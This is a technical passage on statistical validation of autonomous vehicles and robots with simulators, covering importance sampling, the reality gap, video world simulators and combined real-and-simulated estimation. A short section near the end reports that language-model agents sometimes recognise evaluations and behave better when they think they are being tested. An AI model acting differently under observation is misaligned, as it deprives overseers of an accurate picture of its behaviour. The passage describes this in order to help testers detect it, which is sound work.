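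The ideal sampling distribution q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as ordinary use does. Every weight would then equal the failure probability P, and a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this q requires already knowing P, so testers must approximate it. They can instead split a rare event into more common steps. If one run in ten brings the van within two metres of a pedestrian, a tenth of those within one metre, a tenth of those within half a metre, and a tenth of those into contact, the collision rate is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. Testers can estimate the probability of each step with far fewer runs than they would need to estimate the collision rate directly.

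### Two influential driving studies

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied importance sampling to complete driving policies. They simulated six cars on two kilometres of Californian motorway. The policy under test drove one, and networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the others. A run counted as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold. To learn q, the researchers used the cross-entropy method:

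1. Draw a batch of runs from the current distribution.
2. Select the most dangerous, for example the worst 1%.
3. Shift the distribution towards those runs, using their weights.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

The learned traffic boxed in the tested car and approached it faster from behind. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary traffic.

That comparison leaves out the runs spent on learning q. For a policy without a camera, learning q took 500,000 runs, and another 100,000 gave an estimate of 20 dangerous runs per million, with a standard error of 9. Plain sampling would have been more precise for the same total effort. It gave an estimate of 12 per million with a standard error of 3 from 1.3 million runs, which implies a standard error of about 4.6 for 600,000 runs. The method did save effort for a camera-based policy. Learning q took 20,000 runs, and the next 50,000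 gave an estimate with a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 for 50,000 plain runs. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha later used adaptive importance sampling to evaluate OpenPilot, a commercial driving system, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019).

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved much larger savings in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Their simulated drivers behave like recorded ones most of the time. At critical moments, a trained network sets the probability that one nearby car makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes, so the researchers trained the network only on the critical ones. In their basic experiment, on a two-lane motorway, this removed 99.78% of the steps from training.

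Measuring the crash rate to within about 30% took an average of 91,000 tests in the trained, hostile traffic and 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic, about 2,100 times as many. The tested car crashed in 0.32% of runs in the hostile traffic and 0.000016% in ordinary traffic. The unweighted figure was therefore about 20,000 times too high, but the weighted estimate agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic within the precision of the experiment. The trained traffic also gave accurate results for another driving model without retraining, so developers could reuse it to test several versions of a vehicle.

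The savings are larger when crashes are rarer. On 25-kilometre trips, where a crash is more likely than on 400 metres of road, the saving fell to a factor of about 940. This may partly explain why the gains were larger than in O'Kelly and colleagues' study, where the events were more common.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a later paper in the same line of work, separates testing on predefined scenarios from estimating statistical safety. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) add an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence for a finite number of runs. In their tests on a cruise-control system and a drone, the bounds were tighter than those from plain sampling.

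### Missed failures and exploding weights

Mode collapse harms an estimate more than a search. Suppose the van has two kinds of failure, one involving a low sun on a wet road and the other involving cyclists on the wrong side of the street. Each kind occurs in 1 of 20,000 ordinary runs, so the total failure rate is 0.0001. The testers' q has collapsed onto the sun failures. Under q, sun failures occur in 10% of runs, with a weight of 0.0005, and cyclist failures occur in one run in a million, with a weight of 0.00005 / 0.000001 = 50.

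There is a 99.9% chance that no cyclist failure occurs in 900 runs. In that case, the testers estimate the rate at 0.00005, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 10%. If one cyclist failure occurs, it adds 50 / 900 to the estimate, raising it to about 5.6%, more than 500 times the true rate. The estimates still average out to the true rate over very many repetitions, even though almost every one of them is wrong.

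*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, calls the same problem under-coverage. Feng and colleagues encountered a related problem when they trained the traffic network on data generated by its current version. The number of crashes rose during training, but the resulting environment underestimated the crash rate. A test can therefore produce more and more crashes without estimating their rate more accurately.

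Long runs make extreme weights more likely, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratio p/q at each step. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 13,800, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. Feng and colleagues reduce this problem by changing the traffic only at critical moments, so the ratio stays at 1 the rest of the time.

Testers can also limit the weights by drawing some runs from ordinary conditions. If a share α of the runs comes from the targeted distribution and the rest from p, no weight can exceed 1 / (1 − α). This prevents large overestimates. With α = 0.5, the limit is 2, so a single cyclist failure in 900 runs would add at most 0.22 percentage points to the estimate. But the ordinary runs would probably not find cyclist failures that the search missed, because 450 such runs have a 98% chance of containing none.

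Corso and colleagues describe large weights, or an effective sample size far below the actual one, as signs of a poor q. Neither sign appears in the typical case above, because all the observed failures have the same small weight. Testers can protect themselves better by looking for different kinds of failure, with several search methods and starting points, before choosing q.

### Errors in the assumed probabilities

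Every weight contains p, the assumed probability of a condition in ordinary use, and extra runs cannot correct an error in it. Suppose the testers assume that drivers' reaction times follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds. A reaction time over 2 seconds then has a probability of about 0.00003. If 1% of real drivers are distracted, and a tenth of those take longer than 2 seconds, the true probability is at least 0.001, about 30 times higher. The assumed and true distributions look almost the same in the middle, where nearly all the recorded data lie. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises rare-event methods for often relying on simplified probability models.

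Warner and colleagues' noise model shows how this can happen with sensors. It sums the log-probability of the noise at each step, treating each error as independent of the one before. The researchers found that collisions required a leftward bias in the noise. Under such a model, 20 errors in a row to the left have a probability of about one in a million, but a badly calibrated sensor could produce them on every trip. They intended the model to represent the limit of a sensor specification, not real noise, so they make no claim about how often these collisions would happen.

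A wrong p does less harm to a search for failures than to an estimate of their rate. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can still find dangerous scenarios efficiently when p is inaccurate, although the estimated rate is then no longer meaningful. Testers can check how much an estimate depends on p by recalculating the weights of the same runs with other plausible probabilities.

### Failures that only the simulator produces

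A search looks for any input that causes a failure, even if the failure comes from a fault in the simulator. If a programming error lets a simulated pedestrian jump forward two metres between frames, a search for small miss distances is likely to find cases where this happens. In *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) systematically generated risky situations at junctions and found many flaws in the simulator itself. They say random exploration would have been unlikely to find these flaws.

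Developers can check an individual failure by watching the recording, repeating the run in another simulator or staging it on a test track with a dummy. An estimated failure rate is harder to check because it combines thousands of runs. It may include failures that occur only in the simulator, and it omits any real failures that the simulator cannot reproduce.

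## Whether the simulator is a fair stand-in for reality

A failure rate from a simulator applies to real trips only if the van would do about as well on real streets as on simulated ones. Developers can check this most directly by running the same tests in both places and comparing the results. This is slow and expensive, so they also rely on indirect evidence, such as how realistic the images look or how accurately the simulator predicts braking distances.

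### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the reality gap as the difference between a simulated environment and the real one. It has two main parts, one for dynamics and one for perception:

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a), T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s), O_real(· | s) ) ]

T gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s, and O gives the probability of each observation in state s. D is a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over states and actions that occur in the real environment. The performance gap is the difference between a particular policy's results in the two environments:

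G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

J(π) is the average total reward of policy π, or its success rate if a successful run earns 1 and a failed run earns 0.

The reality gap has many causes. Simulators rarely model batteries, for example, although a motor's torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load and varies with temperature and age. On a cold morning, a real van may therefore pull away from a junction more slowly than its simulated copy. Friction is also hard to measure, and it changes over time.

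A large reality gap does not always cause a large performance gap. If every simulated house is the same shade of grey, a policy that relies on the road markings may drive just as well in a real town. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that nobody can copy reality exactly, but that a policy can still transfer well if it is robust to the differences.

A small reality gap can still matter because its effects can build up over a run. Suppose the observations match perfectly, and let D be the largest difference between simulation and reality in the probability of any event in the next step. If D averages 0.001 per step and a run has 300 steps, the van's failure rates in simulation and reality can differ by up to 300 × 0.001 = 0.3. The actual difference may be much smaller, but a small reality gap alone does not rule out a large difference in failure rates.

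A performance gap of zero also does not prove that a simulator is good. Suppose half of the van's trips are on wet days and half are on dry nights. In simulation, the van fails on 4% of the night trips and none of the wet ones, while the real van fails on 4% of the wet trips and none of the night ones. The overall failure rate is 2% in both environments, but developers who trusted the simulation would work on night driving and leave the real problem with wet roads unfixed.

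### False confidence and false alarms

The performance gap is an absolute value, so it is the same for a simulator that is too easy as for one that is too hard. For safety, the direction matters a great deal. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways in which a simulator can give the wrong verdict:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
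|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | Correct pass | False confidence |
| Fails in simulation | False alarm | Correct failure |

False confidence can lead to a dangerous van being on the road, and after a false alarm engineers spend time looking for a fault that exists only in the simulator.

A discrepancy between simulation and reality causes either error only if it changes what the vehicle does by enough to alter the verdict. For example, a van approaching the parked lorry at 20 km/h on a wet road, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, stops within 4.8 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, the simulated van stops about 20 centimetres short and passes the test. But if the real camera and computer take 0.05 seconds longer than the simulated ones, the real van needs 5.1 metres and hits the pedestrian. If the pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, the same delay does not change the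 verdict.

Small errors in a simulator therefore matter most in tests that the van narrowly passes or fails. A search for the smallest miss distance produces many such tests, so its pass/fail results are especially sensitive to the simulator's errors.

An overall agreement rate can hide this problem. Suppose the real van would fail 10 of 1,000 tests and the simulated van passes all 1,000. The results agree on 99% of the tests, but the simulator has missed every failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of disagreement separately, and keeping routine tests apart from borderline ones.

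### The same tests in simulation and on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran matching tests in a simulator and on a real car. They scanned part of a test site in California with lasers and cameras and built a simulated copy, including bumps and cracks in the road. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. They then picked safe and unsafe cases from the simulation and repeated them on the track with a dummy pedestrian.

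Of the 8 track runs based on cases that were unsafe in simulation, 5 (62.5%) were also unsafe, including a collision, and the other 3 were false alarms. Of the runs based on cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe, and none ended in a collision. The simulator therefore missed unsafe behavior in about 1 of 15 of these runs.

Both rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for 5 successes in 8 runs is 24 to 91%. If the 93.3% stands for 14 of 15 runs, as many as 28% of simulated passes could be unsafe on the track. The researchers also ran some cases more than once, so the runs provide less information than the same number of distinct cases would. The sample covers one scenario at one junction, and both simulators and driving software have changed since 2020.

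Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, because the same test can turn out differently each time. If a car fails a borderline test half the time, one run of a perfect simulator would agree with one track run only half the time. Fremont and colleagues saw some variation even between repeated simulations of the same case, because the driving software did not always respond in the same way. To separate chance from simulator error, testers have to repeat each case several times, both in the simulator and on the track.

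A pass-or-fail verdict also doesn't show how badly a run went, so *Mind the Gap!* (2021), which compared virtual and physical tests of a small self-driving car, graded each run. A clean run scored 0. A car that left the road but recovered scored 2 to 6, and one that left it for good scored 11 to 15, with higher scores for failures earlier on the track. A simulated run and a real one can therefore both count as failures but have scores as far apart as 2 and 15.

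The gap is also unlikely to be the same in all conditions. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes an experiment in which it was larger at night and in rain than by day. Night trips account for 70% of the van's failures, so if the same were true for the van, its developers' estimate would depend most on the conditions that the simulator represents least well.

### Comparing simulators with each other

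Running each test in several simulators is cheaper than running it on a track. *SimFusion* (2026) ran 592 scenarios in a simple simulator and a more detailed one, and used the results to train a program that predicts when the two will agree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) used three simulators and assumed that a failure in all three was a genuine fault in the driving system.

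This assumption helps reduce false alarms, because a failure caused by one simulator's programming error is unlikely to appear in the others. It helps much less against false confidence. If all three simulators leave out reflections from wet asphalt, a van may pass in all of them and still fail on a real wet street. Discarding failures that appear in only one simulator can even increase false confidence, since that simulator may be the only one that models the cause. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with reality, and they want tool developers to document the assumptions simulators share.

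### What researchers measure

Lambertenghi and colleagues also reviewed research on the reality gap in driving. In May 2026 they searched for peer-reviewed work published since 2018 and selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. Of the selected studies, 76% tried to reduce the gap and 24% only measured it.

Nearly all the studies (94%) reported some kind of measurement or validation, but often of only one link between a discrepancy and a verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements into four main families:

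| What researchers compared | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception, such as image similarity | 107 |
| The driving system's behaviour, such as its speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one family, and three used all four. Only eight reported how often the system passed its tests or had to disengage. So a study that finds simulated images to be 20% more realistic usually doesn't show whether the van would steer differently, let alone whether any test result would change.

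The count does not prove that the other 174 studies were inadequate, since a paper on laser sensors, for example, may need only sensor measurements to support its claim. Studies that used several families may not have traced how a discrepancy in one affected the next, and Lambertenghi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how many did. Their search also excluded industrial reports, so manufacturers may have better evidence that they have not published in journals.

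Methods for reducing the gap between simulation and reality often had less support than measurements of it. Of the 103 studies that proposed such a method without also measuring the gap, 45 compared simulation directly with matching real data, and 15 had no substantive evaluation. Even a method that works may leave the simulator too inaccurate for the decision at hand.

### Real equipment in a simulated test

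Many tests are partly simulated and partly real. To describe them, Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components:

| Component | What it includes | Real version for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The road and conditions such as weather | A wet street |
| Actors | Other road users and their behaviour | A person crossing |
| Perception | Sensors and the observations they supply | Cameras filming the street |
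| Localization | The estimate of the van's position and motion | Satellite positioning on the move |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes and vehicle dynamics | The van's tyres on the road |
| Control unit | The onboard computer and driving software | The computer installed in the van |

Suppose the van drives on an empty airfield while a program inserts a simulated pedestrian into its camera images. The van, its brakes and the asphalt are real, so if the van stops in time, the test is good evidence about its braking on that surface. But it is weak evidence that the cameras would detect a real person in a dark coat at dusk, because the program drew the pedestrian. A test with real equipment is good evidence only about the components that are real, and only in the conditions tested.

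Recordings, such as footage of a real street, can show whether a detector works equally well on simulated and real images, but they support only open-loop tests. Of the 235 studies, 55 compared their results with an entirely real reference, but in five of those the reference consisted only of recordings.

Checking each component separately may also overlook problems that arise when the components work together. Suppose the van fails to notice a pedestrian only if its camera and its radar both miss them, and each misses 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.01% of pedestrians. If the misses always occur together, for example in the heaviest rain, both sensors miss 1%. A simulator that reproduces each sensor's error rate exactly but treats the misses as independent could therefore underestimate how often the van fails to notice a pedestrian by a factor of 100.

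### Rules for accepting simulation evidence

Regulators and safety assessors have to decide whether a simulator is credible enough to support a manufacturer's claim. The New Assessment/Test Method (NATM), developed under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), offers guidance. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, its guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the conditions compared. If the van's developers have compared simulated braking with physical braking only on dry and damp roads, they need to justify trusting the simulator's results on wet leaves.

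Following this advice does not establish how large a discrepancy is acceptable. In 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues still describe turning the guidelines' aims into measurable limits as future work. They also leave open which physical comparisons are sufficient, how far evidence extends beyond them, and how the remaining uncertainty should affect approval. For now, assessors have to rely partly on their own judgement.

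Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has a virtual testing protocol that combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. The protocol allows idealised perception, in which the simulator gives the driving system the true positions of other road users instead of making it detect them. This is reasonable for testing how the car responds to a known hazard, but it doesn't test whether the car can detect the hazard. Suppose a car responds correctly to 99.9% of pedestrians whose position it knows, but its detector misses 2% of pedestrians in low sun. The simulated failure rate is 0.1%, while the real rate in low sun is about 2.1%. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that qualification under the protocol supports a limited assessment, but does not establish robust perception or good performance outside the procedure.

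Evidence that a simulator matches reality can also go out of date. If the developers fit a new camera, their earlier comparison of real and simulated images may no longer apply, but their braking comparison probably still does. A retrained policy may get into situations where nobody has checked the simulator against reality. Developers can avoid repeating every comparison after each change if they record which comparison supports which claim.

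### Simulators that generate video

In a conventional simulator, somebody has to build each object and specify its physical properties, which is difficult for cloth, liquids and people. A learned video simulator instead predicts the next frames the robot's cameras will record, based on the current images and the robot's planned movement. The policy uses the predicted frames to choose its next movement, and the process repeats.

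Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the company's video model, Veo 2, on robot data and used it to evaluate policies for a two-armed robot (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials covering eight policies and five tasks. The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately across 80 combinations of scene and instruction that resembled the training data.

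They then used an image editor to change the scenes by adding a coloured cloth as a new background, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would lower its success rate the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86.

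That correlation is based on only four or five points. If the predictions were unrelated to the real results, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still appear about 14% of the time with four points, one for each kind of change, and about 6% of the time with five, if the unaltered scenes are included. The study also reports a ranking error of 0.06, where 0 is a perfect order, so the predictions must have tied at least two conditions or put them in the wrong order. If there was only one such pair, the real success rates of its two conditions differed by 12 to 15 percentage points.

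The predicted success rates were also consistently lower than the real ones, an error that correlation does not measure. If three policies succeed in 90, 80 and 70% of real trials and a simulator predicts 45, 40 and 35%, the correlation is 1. The simulator would rank the policies correctly, but developers could not use it to check whether any of them meets an 85% requirement unless they first used real trials to correct the bias.

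The video simulator was also useful for finding specific failures. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop while scissors lay on the keyboard. The researchers reproduced both failures with real props. But they also report videos in which an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. They found contact with small objects especially hard to simulate, and each run lasted only eight seconds.

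Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, extended the runs to 30 seconds. They started their simulator from the first images of real trials on RoboArena, a public benchmark for robot arms, and generated 4,186 runs of eight policies. A language model that can interpret images scored each run from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their results on the real leaderboard. The evaluation took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or about a minute and a half per run.

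The scoring had to allow for the simulator's errors. If the robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes from the video, a pass-or-fail score counts this as a failure by the policy. Jeon and colleagues used the scoring model to check the robot's wrist-camera images for such errors and give partial credit for progress up to that point. With pass-or-fail scores, the correlation between the simulated and real rankings fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

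They also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a disaster site, and the simulator's results again correlated highly (0.970) with the leaderboard. The leaderboard contains no trials in spacecraft or disaster sites, so this shows that the simulator ranked the policies in much the same order in the edited scenes, but not that the order would be correct in those places.

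Video can also look convincing when the world it shows is inconsistent. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists objects that appear, disappear or deform impossibly among the common errors of video models. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes smooth transitions between frames from consistency in the underlying world. In a simulated street, a pedestrian might walk behind a parked lorry and never come out. Every frame would look plausible, and the van would pass a test it might have failed if the pedestrian had reappeared.

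### Policies that exploit the simulator

A high correlation between simulated and real results may not hold for the next policy. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors. If a simulated object sticks to the gripper at the slightest touch, a policy trained in that simulator may learn to tap objects instead of grasping them, which would raise its simulated score but worsen its real performance. Choromanski and colleagues trained their policies on recordings of people operating real robots, so those policies could not have learned to exploit Veo's errors.

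Developers can run into a milder form of the problem without training in the simulator, just by using it to choose between similar policies. Suppose a simulator's errors vary from policy to policy with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The correlation between simulated and real results would be about 0.98 among policies whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only about 0.45 among versions of one policy whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points.

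If the true rates and the errors follow independent bell curves, the version with the highest simulated score out of 100 such versions would appear about 11 points better than the average version but would really be only about 2 points better. A simulator that reliably separates good policies from bad ones can therefore still be a poor tool for fine-tuning. The developers need to test the chosen version in real trials, because they cannot tell from earlier comparisons with other policies how much of its lead is due to simulator error.

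### The same output from different evidence

A perception model may give the same answer for a real image and its simulated copy while relying on different parts of each. A steering network might follow the lane markings on a real street but the edge of the sky in a simulated one. It could then give the same steering angle for both images on a straight road but different angles on a bend. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, propose a test of whether a model relies on the same parts of both images.

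For each image, a program looks for a small change to the pixels that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change most form a map M of the evidence that the network relies on. The researchers average each map onto a grid of 16 × 16 cells and compare the real and simulated versions:

distance = (1/256) Σ (M_real − M_sim)²,

where the sum covers all 256 cells. A distance of zero means that the two maps are identical.

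To test the method, Safaei and colleagues made two copies of a steering network. They trained one to steer by a small patch in the corner of the image, whose brightness encoded the steering angle. They trained the other on images where the patch carried no information, so it had to use the road. They then tested both on images in which the patch encoded the original network's steering angle. Both copies agreed with the original equally well, so their outputs did not show which one was using the patch. The maps did distinguish them, because the first copy's evidence was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, and its map was 2.1 times as far from the original's as the second copy's was.

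The main experiment used 96 pairs of real and simulated street scenes, ten image generators and three perception networks, for 2,880 comparisons. Agreement between outputs correlated at best weakly with agreement between maps (+0.22, −0.14 and −0.09 for the three networks). In 14.8% of comparisons, the simulated image looked faithful and gave a similar output, but the network relied on noticeably different evidence.

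Safaei and colleagues defined "faithful" and "different" by ranking the comparisons against each other, so 13.5% would have fallen into this category if the two rankings had been unrelated. The observed percentage is therefore better evidence that output checks and evidence checks measure different things than that one in seven simulated tests is invalid.

The maps are also uncertain. When the researchers used a second method to find the evidence, its distances agreed closely with the first method's for the network that finds drivable road (a correlation of 0.87), but hardly at all for the steering and lane-line networks (0.13 and 0.11). The planted-patch experiment worked only for steering. The experiments used single images, so they could not show whether a difference in evidence would change how a vehicle drives. Safaei and colleagues recommend using the method to flag simulated scenes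 for closer inspection, and say that a small distance does not show that a system is safe.

### Agents that recognise a test

Tests can also create false confidence in language-model agents, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Developers often test these agents in simulated settings, such as an invented company with fictional emails and files. Laboratories including Anthropic and OpenAI have reported that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and that they tend to behave better in those cases. In some experiments, a model misbehaved more often after researchers made it less likely to treat the scenario as a test. Repeating the same test thousands of times does not solve this problem, because the model may recognise the test every time.

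Testers can make the test settings harder to distinguish from real use and compare the results with the agent's behaviour in monitored deployments. They can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but an agent may detect a test without mentioning it. A similar problem can arise in a driving network that has no concept of a test. If simulated images are slightly smoother than real ones, a network trained on both may learn to respond differently to smooth images, and its simulated results would then be poor predictors of how it drives on the street.

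## Combining simulated and real trials

Developers can still use an inaccurate simulator if they measure how inaccurate it is. To do this, they run a small number of paired trials, in which the same policy attempts the same task in matching real and simulated conditions. They use the results to estimate how much the simulator overstates or understates success on average, then correct the average of thousands of further simulated runs by that amount.

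Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference and use it to combine a few reliable measurements with many predictions that are easy to produce. For example, astronomers can correct a computer's classification of a huge set of galaxies by checking a small sample by eye.

### Correcting a simulator with 50 real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the idea to robot arms in a method called SureSim. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

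(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ f′ⱼ.

Yᵢ is the result of real run i, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and fᵢ is the result of the matching simulated run. There are n such pairs, and f′ⱼ is the result of the j-th of N further simulated runs. The first term, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average difference between the paired real and simulated results. The second is the simulator's estimate. Any average bias in the simulator enters the two terms with opposite signs and cancels, so the combined estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is poor.

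Suppose a robot arm loads parcels into the delivery van, and its developers run 50 paired trials:

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 33 | 6 | 39 |
| Simulated failure | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

In two of the 50 pairs only the real arm succeeded, and in six only the simulated arm did, so the rectifier is (2 − 6) / 50 = −8%. If the simulated arm succeeds in 80% of 5,000 further runs, the estimate of the real arm's success rate is 80% − 8% = 72%.

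The real arm succeeded in 70% of its trials. The estimate is higher because the simulated arm did slightly worse in the 50 paired conditions (78%) than in the 5,000 others (80%). This suggests that the 50 conditions were a little harder than average, and the estimate corrects for this.

To find the standard error, the developers need the variance of the paired differences. A difference is 1 or −1 in 16% of pairs and 0 in the rest, with an average of −0.08, so its variance is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.1536. The standard error of the combined estimate is

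√(0.1536/50 + 0.16/5,000) = √(0.003072 + 0.000032) = 5.6 percentage points.

With the 50 real trials alone, the standard error would be √(0.21/50) = 6.5 percentage points. Adding the simulator therefore reduces it by about 14%, which would otherwise have taken 18 more real trials.

Even an unlimited number of further simulated runs would reduce the standard error only from 5.57 to 5.54 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the first term under the square root, which depends on the 50 pairs.

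The gain also depends on how often the simulated and real results match within each pair, not only on the simulator's success rate. Suppose the real and simulated arms still succeeded 35 and 39 times, but disagreed in 12 pairs instead of 8, with only the real arm succeeding in 4 of them and only the simulated arm in the other 8. The estimate would still be 72%, but its standard error would be 6.9 points, larger than with the real trials alone. Combining the results helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real results do.

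### SureSim's experiments

Badithela and colleagues tested policies on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and in simulation with copies of the same objects. Each policy had to pick up an object and put it on a plate or in a box, with partial credit for a successful grasp. The results varied from run to run even when the arm started from the same position. To get steadier predictions, they used the same random seed in both settings and, for each real run, averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions.

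In each of the three comparisons below, they used 60 pairs:

| Policy | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained on one object | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

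For the diffusion policy, simulating 700 more objects reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, a modest gain for so much simulation. The intervals for π₀ with four starting positions stopped narrowing after about 500 more runs, as expected if the pairs limited the precision.

The simulator did not help with the three easier positions. The real arm rarely failed there, and the simulator did not predict the few failures that occurred.

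The savings also depend on the extra simulated objects resembling the real ones. Badithela and colleagues made the simulated copies from photographs of the real objects, but took the extra objects from an existing library and removed those without a real counterpart. With four starting positions, π₀ had an average simulated score of 0.82 on the copies and 0.77 on the extra objects. These figures imply a combined estimate of about 0.78, compared with an average real score of 0.83. If the extra objects were harder because they came from a different source, the method would have introduced an error of nearly five percentage points while narrowing the interval.

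### Sim2Val and control variates

The SureSim formula applies the simulator's results at full strength. An older statistical technique, control variates, gives them less weight when they predict the real results poorly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used it to test vehicles and robots, with the estimate

(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − βfᵢ) + (1/N) Σ βf′ⱼ.

With β = 1 this is the SureSim formula, and with β = 0 it is the average of the real trials alone. If ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, the best choice of β gives a variance of

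(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² N/(N + n)).

The loading arm's paired results have a correlation of 0.60, and the best β is about 0.66. The estimate becomes 71.3%, with a standard error 20% smaller than with real trials alone. At that correlation, the 50 pairs can't give a more precise estimate than about 78 real trials would, however many simulated runs the developers add. With a perfect correlation, each simulated run would be as informative as a real one.

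Sim2Val came close to that limit in a driving experiment. Luo and colleagues had 138 real recordings of a car at intersections and rebuilt each scene in a simulator. They measured the car's closest distance to another vehicle, which had a correlation of 0.995 between the real and simulated scenes. With 781 more simulated events, they estimated the average closest distance as precisely as 807 real events would. The figure of 807 is calculated, and 138 pairs plus 781 simulated events could match at most 919 real events.

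This result is about an average distance, so it does not mean that 138 drives can replace 807 in a safety case. The average could be about 10 metres whether the car never collides or collides once in a thousand intersections. The simulator also started from recordings of the same drives, which probably contributed to the very high correlation.

The gain was almost zero for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely it followed speed commands in 200 paired trials and 400 further simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and they calculate that 145 pairs would then be as informative as 200 real trials. Including the 50 training pairs brings the total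 to 195, so the method saves only five real trials unless the developers can train the model on data they already have.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Badithela and colleagues object that control-variate intervals can contain the true value less often than they should. The intervals depend on a variance estimated from the paired trials, and that estimate can be too low when the sample is small.

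In the extreme case, if all 50 of the loading arm's pairs had agreed, the estimated variance of the differences would be zero. The combined estimate would then appear as precise as 5,000 real trials, with a standard error of 0.6 points. But 50 agreements show only, with 95% confidence, that simulated and real outcomes differ in less than 5.8% of trials, so the true success rate could be several points away from the estimate.

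SureSim's intervals avoid this problem by using an imaginary betting game. For each possible value m of the true average, a gambler starts with £1 and bets against m on each result in turn. If m is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching £10. The tester rules out every value of m for which the gambler reaches £10, and the remaining values form a 90% interval. The method is valid for any number of independent trials, provided every score lies within a known range.

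Badithela and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data, where they knew the true average. With 100 pairs, SureSim's intervals contained that average as often as they should in every setting. As the number of simulated results grew, the control-variate intervals sometimes contained it less often than they should. This happened in the settings where they were narrower than SureSim's, and a tester with real data would not know whether it was happening.

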